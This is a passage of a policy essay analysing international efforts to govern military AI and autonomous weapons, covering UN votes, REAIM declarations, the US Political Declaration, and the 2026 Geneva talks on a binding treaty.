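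The figures for 2024 come from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, and those for 2025 from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It also voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in a United Nations committee in 2023, when China abstained and 164 states voted in favour. The Dutch hosts didn't invite Russia to the 2023 summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, so its absence from that list isn't evidence of its view of the text.

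None of these texts limits how fast a country may develop military AI. The Political Declaration comes closest to slowing development, because legal reviews and tests take time, but each government decides how much testing is enough. The A Coruña document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), opens with the benefits of military AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger and protecting civilians better. Its signers agreed to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. A government could easily use that exception to share nothing.

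### Breadth against content

Governments that want to develop AI quickly are probably more willing to sign loosely worded texts, which let them carry on as before, than texts that set precise limits. If so, demanding texts will rarely get many signatures.

Three of the UN votes in the table come close to testing this, because the same governments voted on the same morning. The resolution that only arranged talks on military AI got 94% of the votes, with abstentions included in the total. The one that looked ahead to negotiations on autonomous weapons got 93%. The one that demanded human control over nuclear command systems got 69%, and six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed it.

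The trade-off explains the third result better than the American votes. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed all three resolutions, including one that only arranged meetings, so softer wording didn't win them over. Britain and France opposed only the nuclear text. Yet in 2022 Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, so they seem to object less to limits they write themselves.

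The Political Declaration is a better example of giving up content. The American draft of February 2023 included that same promise about nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed in November did not. The omission may not be what won signatures, because the Seoul Blueprint included nearly the same promise ten months later and got more signatures than the Declaration had.

China did not endorse the Blueprint, although it had endorsed the vaguer text in The Hague. Two months after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint goes further because it also covers every action critical to informing that decision, which could include using AI to analyse warnings of an attack. China accepted only the narrower promise, as the trade-off predicts, though it may have had other reasons for not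 endorsing the Blueprint.

Several results fit badly:

- **The American reversal.** The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, as Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime". The government in Washington had changed much more than the wording had.
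- **A Coruña.** The text was voluntary, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed it on the day. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, calls it the first REAIM document without the support of either the United States or China. According to Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, tensions between the United States and Europe made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly.
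- **A resolution on civilian AI.** In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the European Union objected as well as the United States. The dispute concerned which institution should lead, and a softer description of AI's risks wouldn't have settled it.

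A government that wants faster AI development can therefore sign a loosely worded text, but only if it wants a common text at all. Since 2025 the American government mostly hasn't wanted one. I'd give that reluctance more weight in these cases than any single phrase.

The number of signatures can also understate a declaration's importance. The 45 countries listed in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) include Britain, France, Turkey and Ukraine, which all make military drones. A promise from this group matters more for the use of AI in war than the same promise from 45 countries with small armies and no arms industry.

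### How a voluntary text can change behaviour

A voluntary principle can become legally binding when a government writes it into a procurement contract. For example, a defence ministry that has endorsed the Political Declaration and is buying a drone that recognises targets could make the testing the Declaration calls for a term of the contract. A manufacturer that skips the tests may then lose its payment, even though no treaty requires them. The contract also binds private companies, which don't sign declarations between states.

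Military doctrine can have a similar effect inside a country's own forces. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development begins. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, a month before the United States proposed the Political Declaration, which offered some of the same practices to other countries. An officer can more easily refuse to use an untested weapon by citing a directive than by citing a summit speech, but the department that issued the directive can withdraw it.

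Reputation is a weaker pressure. A government that has promised to keep humans responsible for its weapons must explain itself to allies when one of those weapons kills the wrong people. This pressure works only if someone finds out, and armies keep the details of their targeting software secret.

Voluntary texts can also supply wording for later treaties and laws. The best-documented case in AI is the OECD's definition of an AI system. As updated in 2023, it covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both adopted nearly the same definition in 2024, so companies now have to check whether their software meets a definition that OECD committees wrote.

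This is real influence, but governments adopt a definition much more readily than a limit, because even those that intend to regulate very little need to define AI first.

### Whether voluntary norms delay binding law

Critics reply that voluntary norms give military powers something to offer in place of a treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), blames the lack of results mainly on the rule that all members must agree, which it says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have exploited.

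The events of autumn 2026 support much of this complaint. On 5 September the 128 members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At the review conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

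The conference gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* quotes a diplomat at the conference who said a binding protocol "remains a possibility". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

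Russia's legal argument has some merit. The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons, so an army may not use one to attack civilians deliberately. But the law of war relies on people to judge, for example, whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The existing rules don't settle how much of that judgement a commander may leave to software, or who is responsible when the software gets it wrong.

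It is less clear that voluntary norms caused the delay. Even without the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits, Russia alone could have blocked a treaty in Geneva. But the American preference for voluntary norms suggests that they make it easier for a government to refuse a treaty, because it can cite them as proof that it is doing something. The new mandate sets a deadline, but there is no penalty for missing it.

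The two years matter because weapons are harder to ban once armies depend on them. In 1995 the same convention banned blinding laser weapons, and the United States, China and Russia all eventually joined the ban. It is an exception to the trade-off between breadth and content, since it is precise and binding and has all three powers behind it. But few armies had come to rely on such lasers, so they were easy to give up. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years.

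It may still be early enough to agree on international rules for autonomous weapons. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widely used (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). That may have changed by 2028. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country was one of the seven, told the agency that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

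Supporters of a treaty could leave Geneva and negotiate without the countries that object. Campaigners did this after the same convention failed to ban landmines in 1996. More than 160 countries joined the resulting 1997 treaty, but the United States, China and Russia did not. The UN's nuclear ban treaty had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed.

The landmine treaty still did a great deal of good, as its members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. But it has proved fragile where members fear a neighbour that never joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left since late 2025, citing the threat from Russia. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would probably face the same pressure to leave. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones, would have little reason to join while it is at war.
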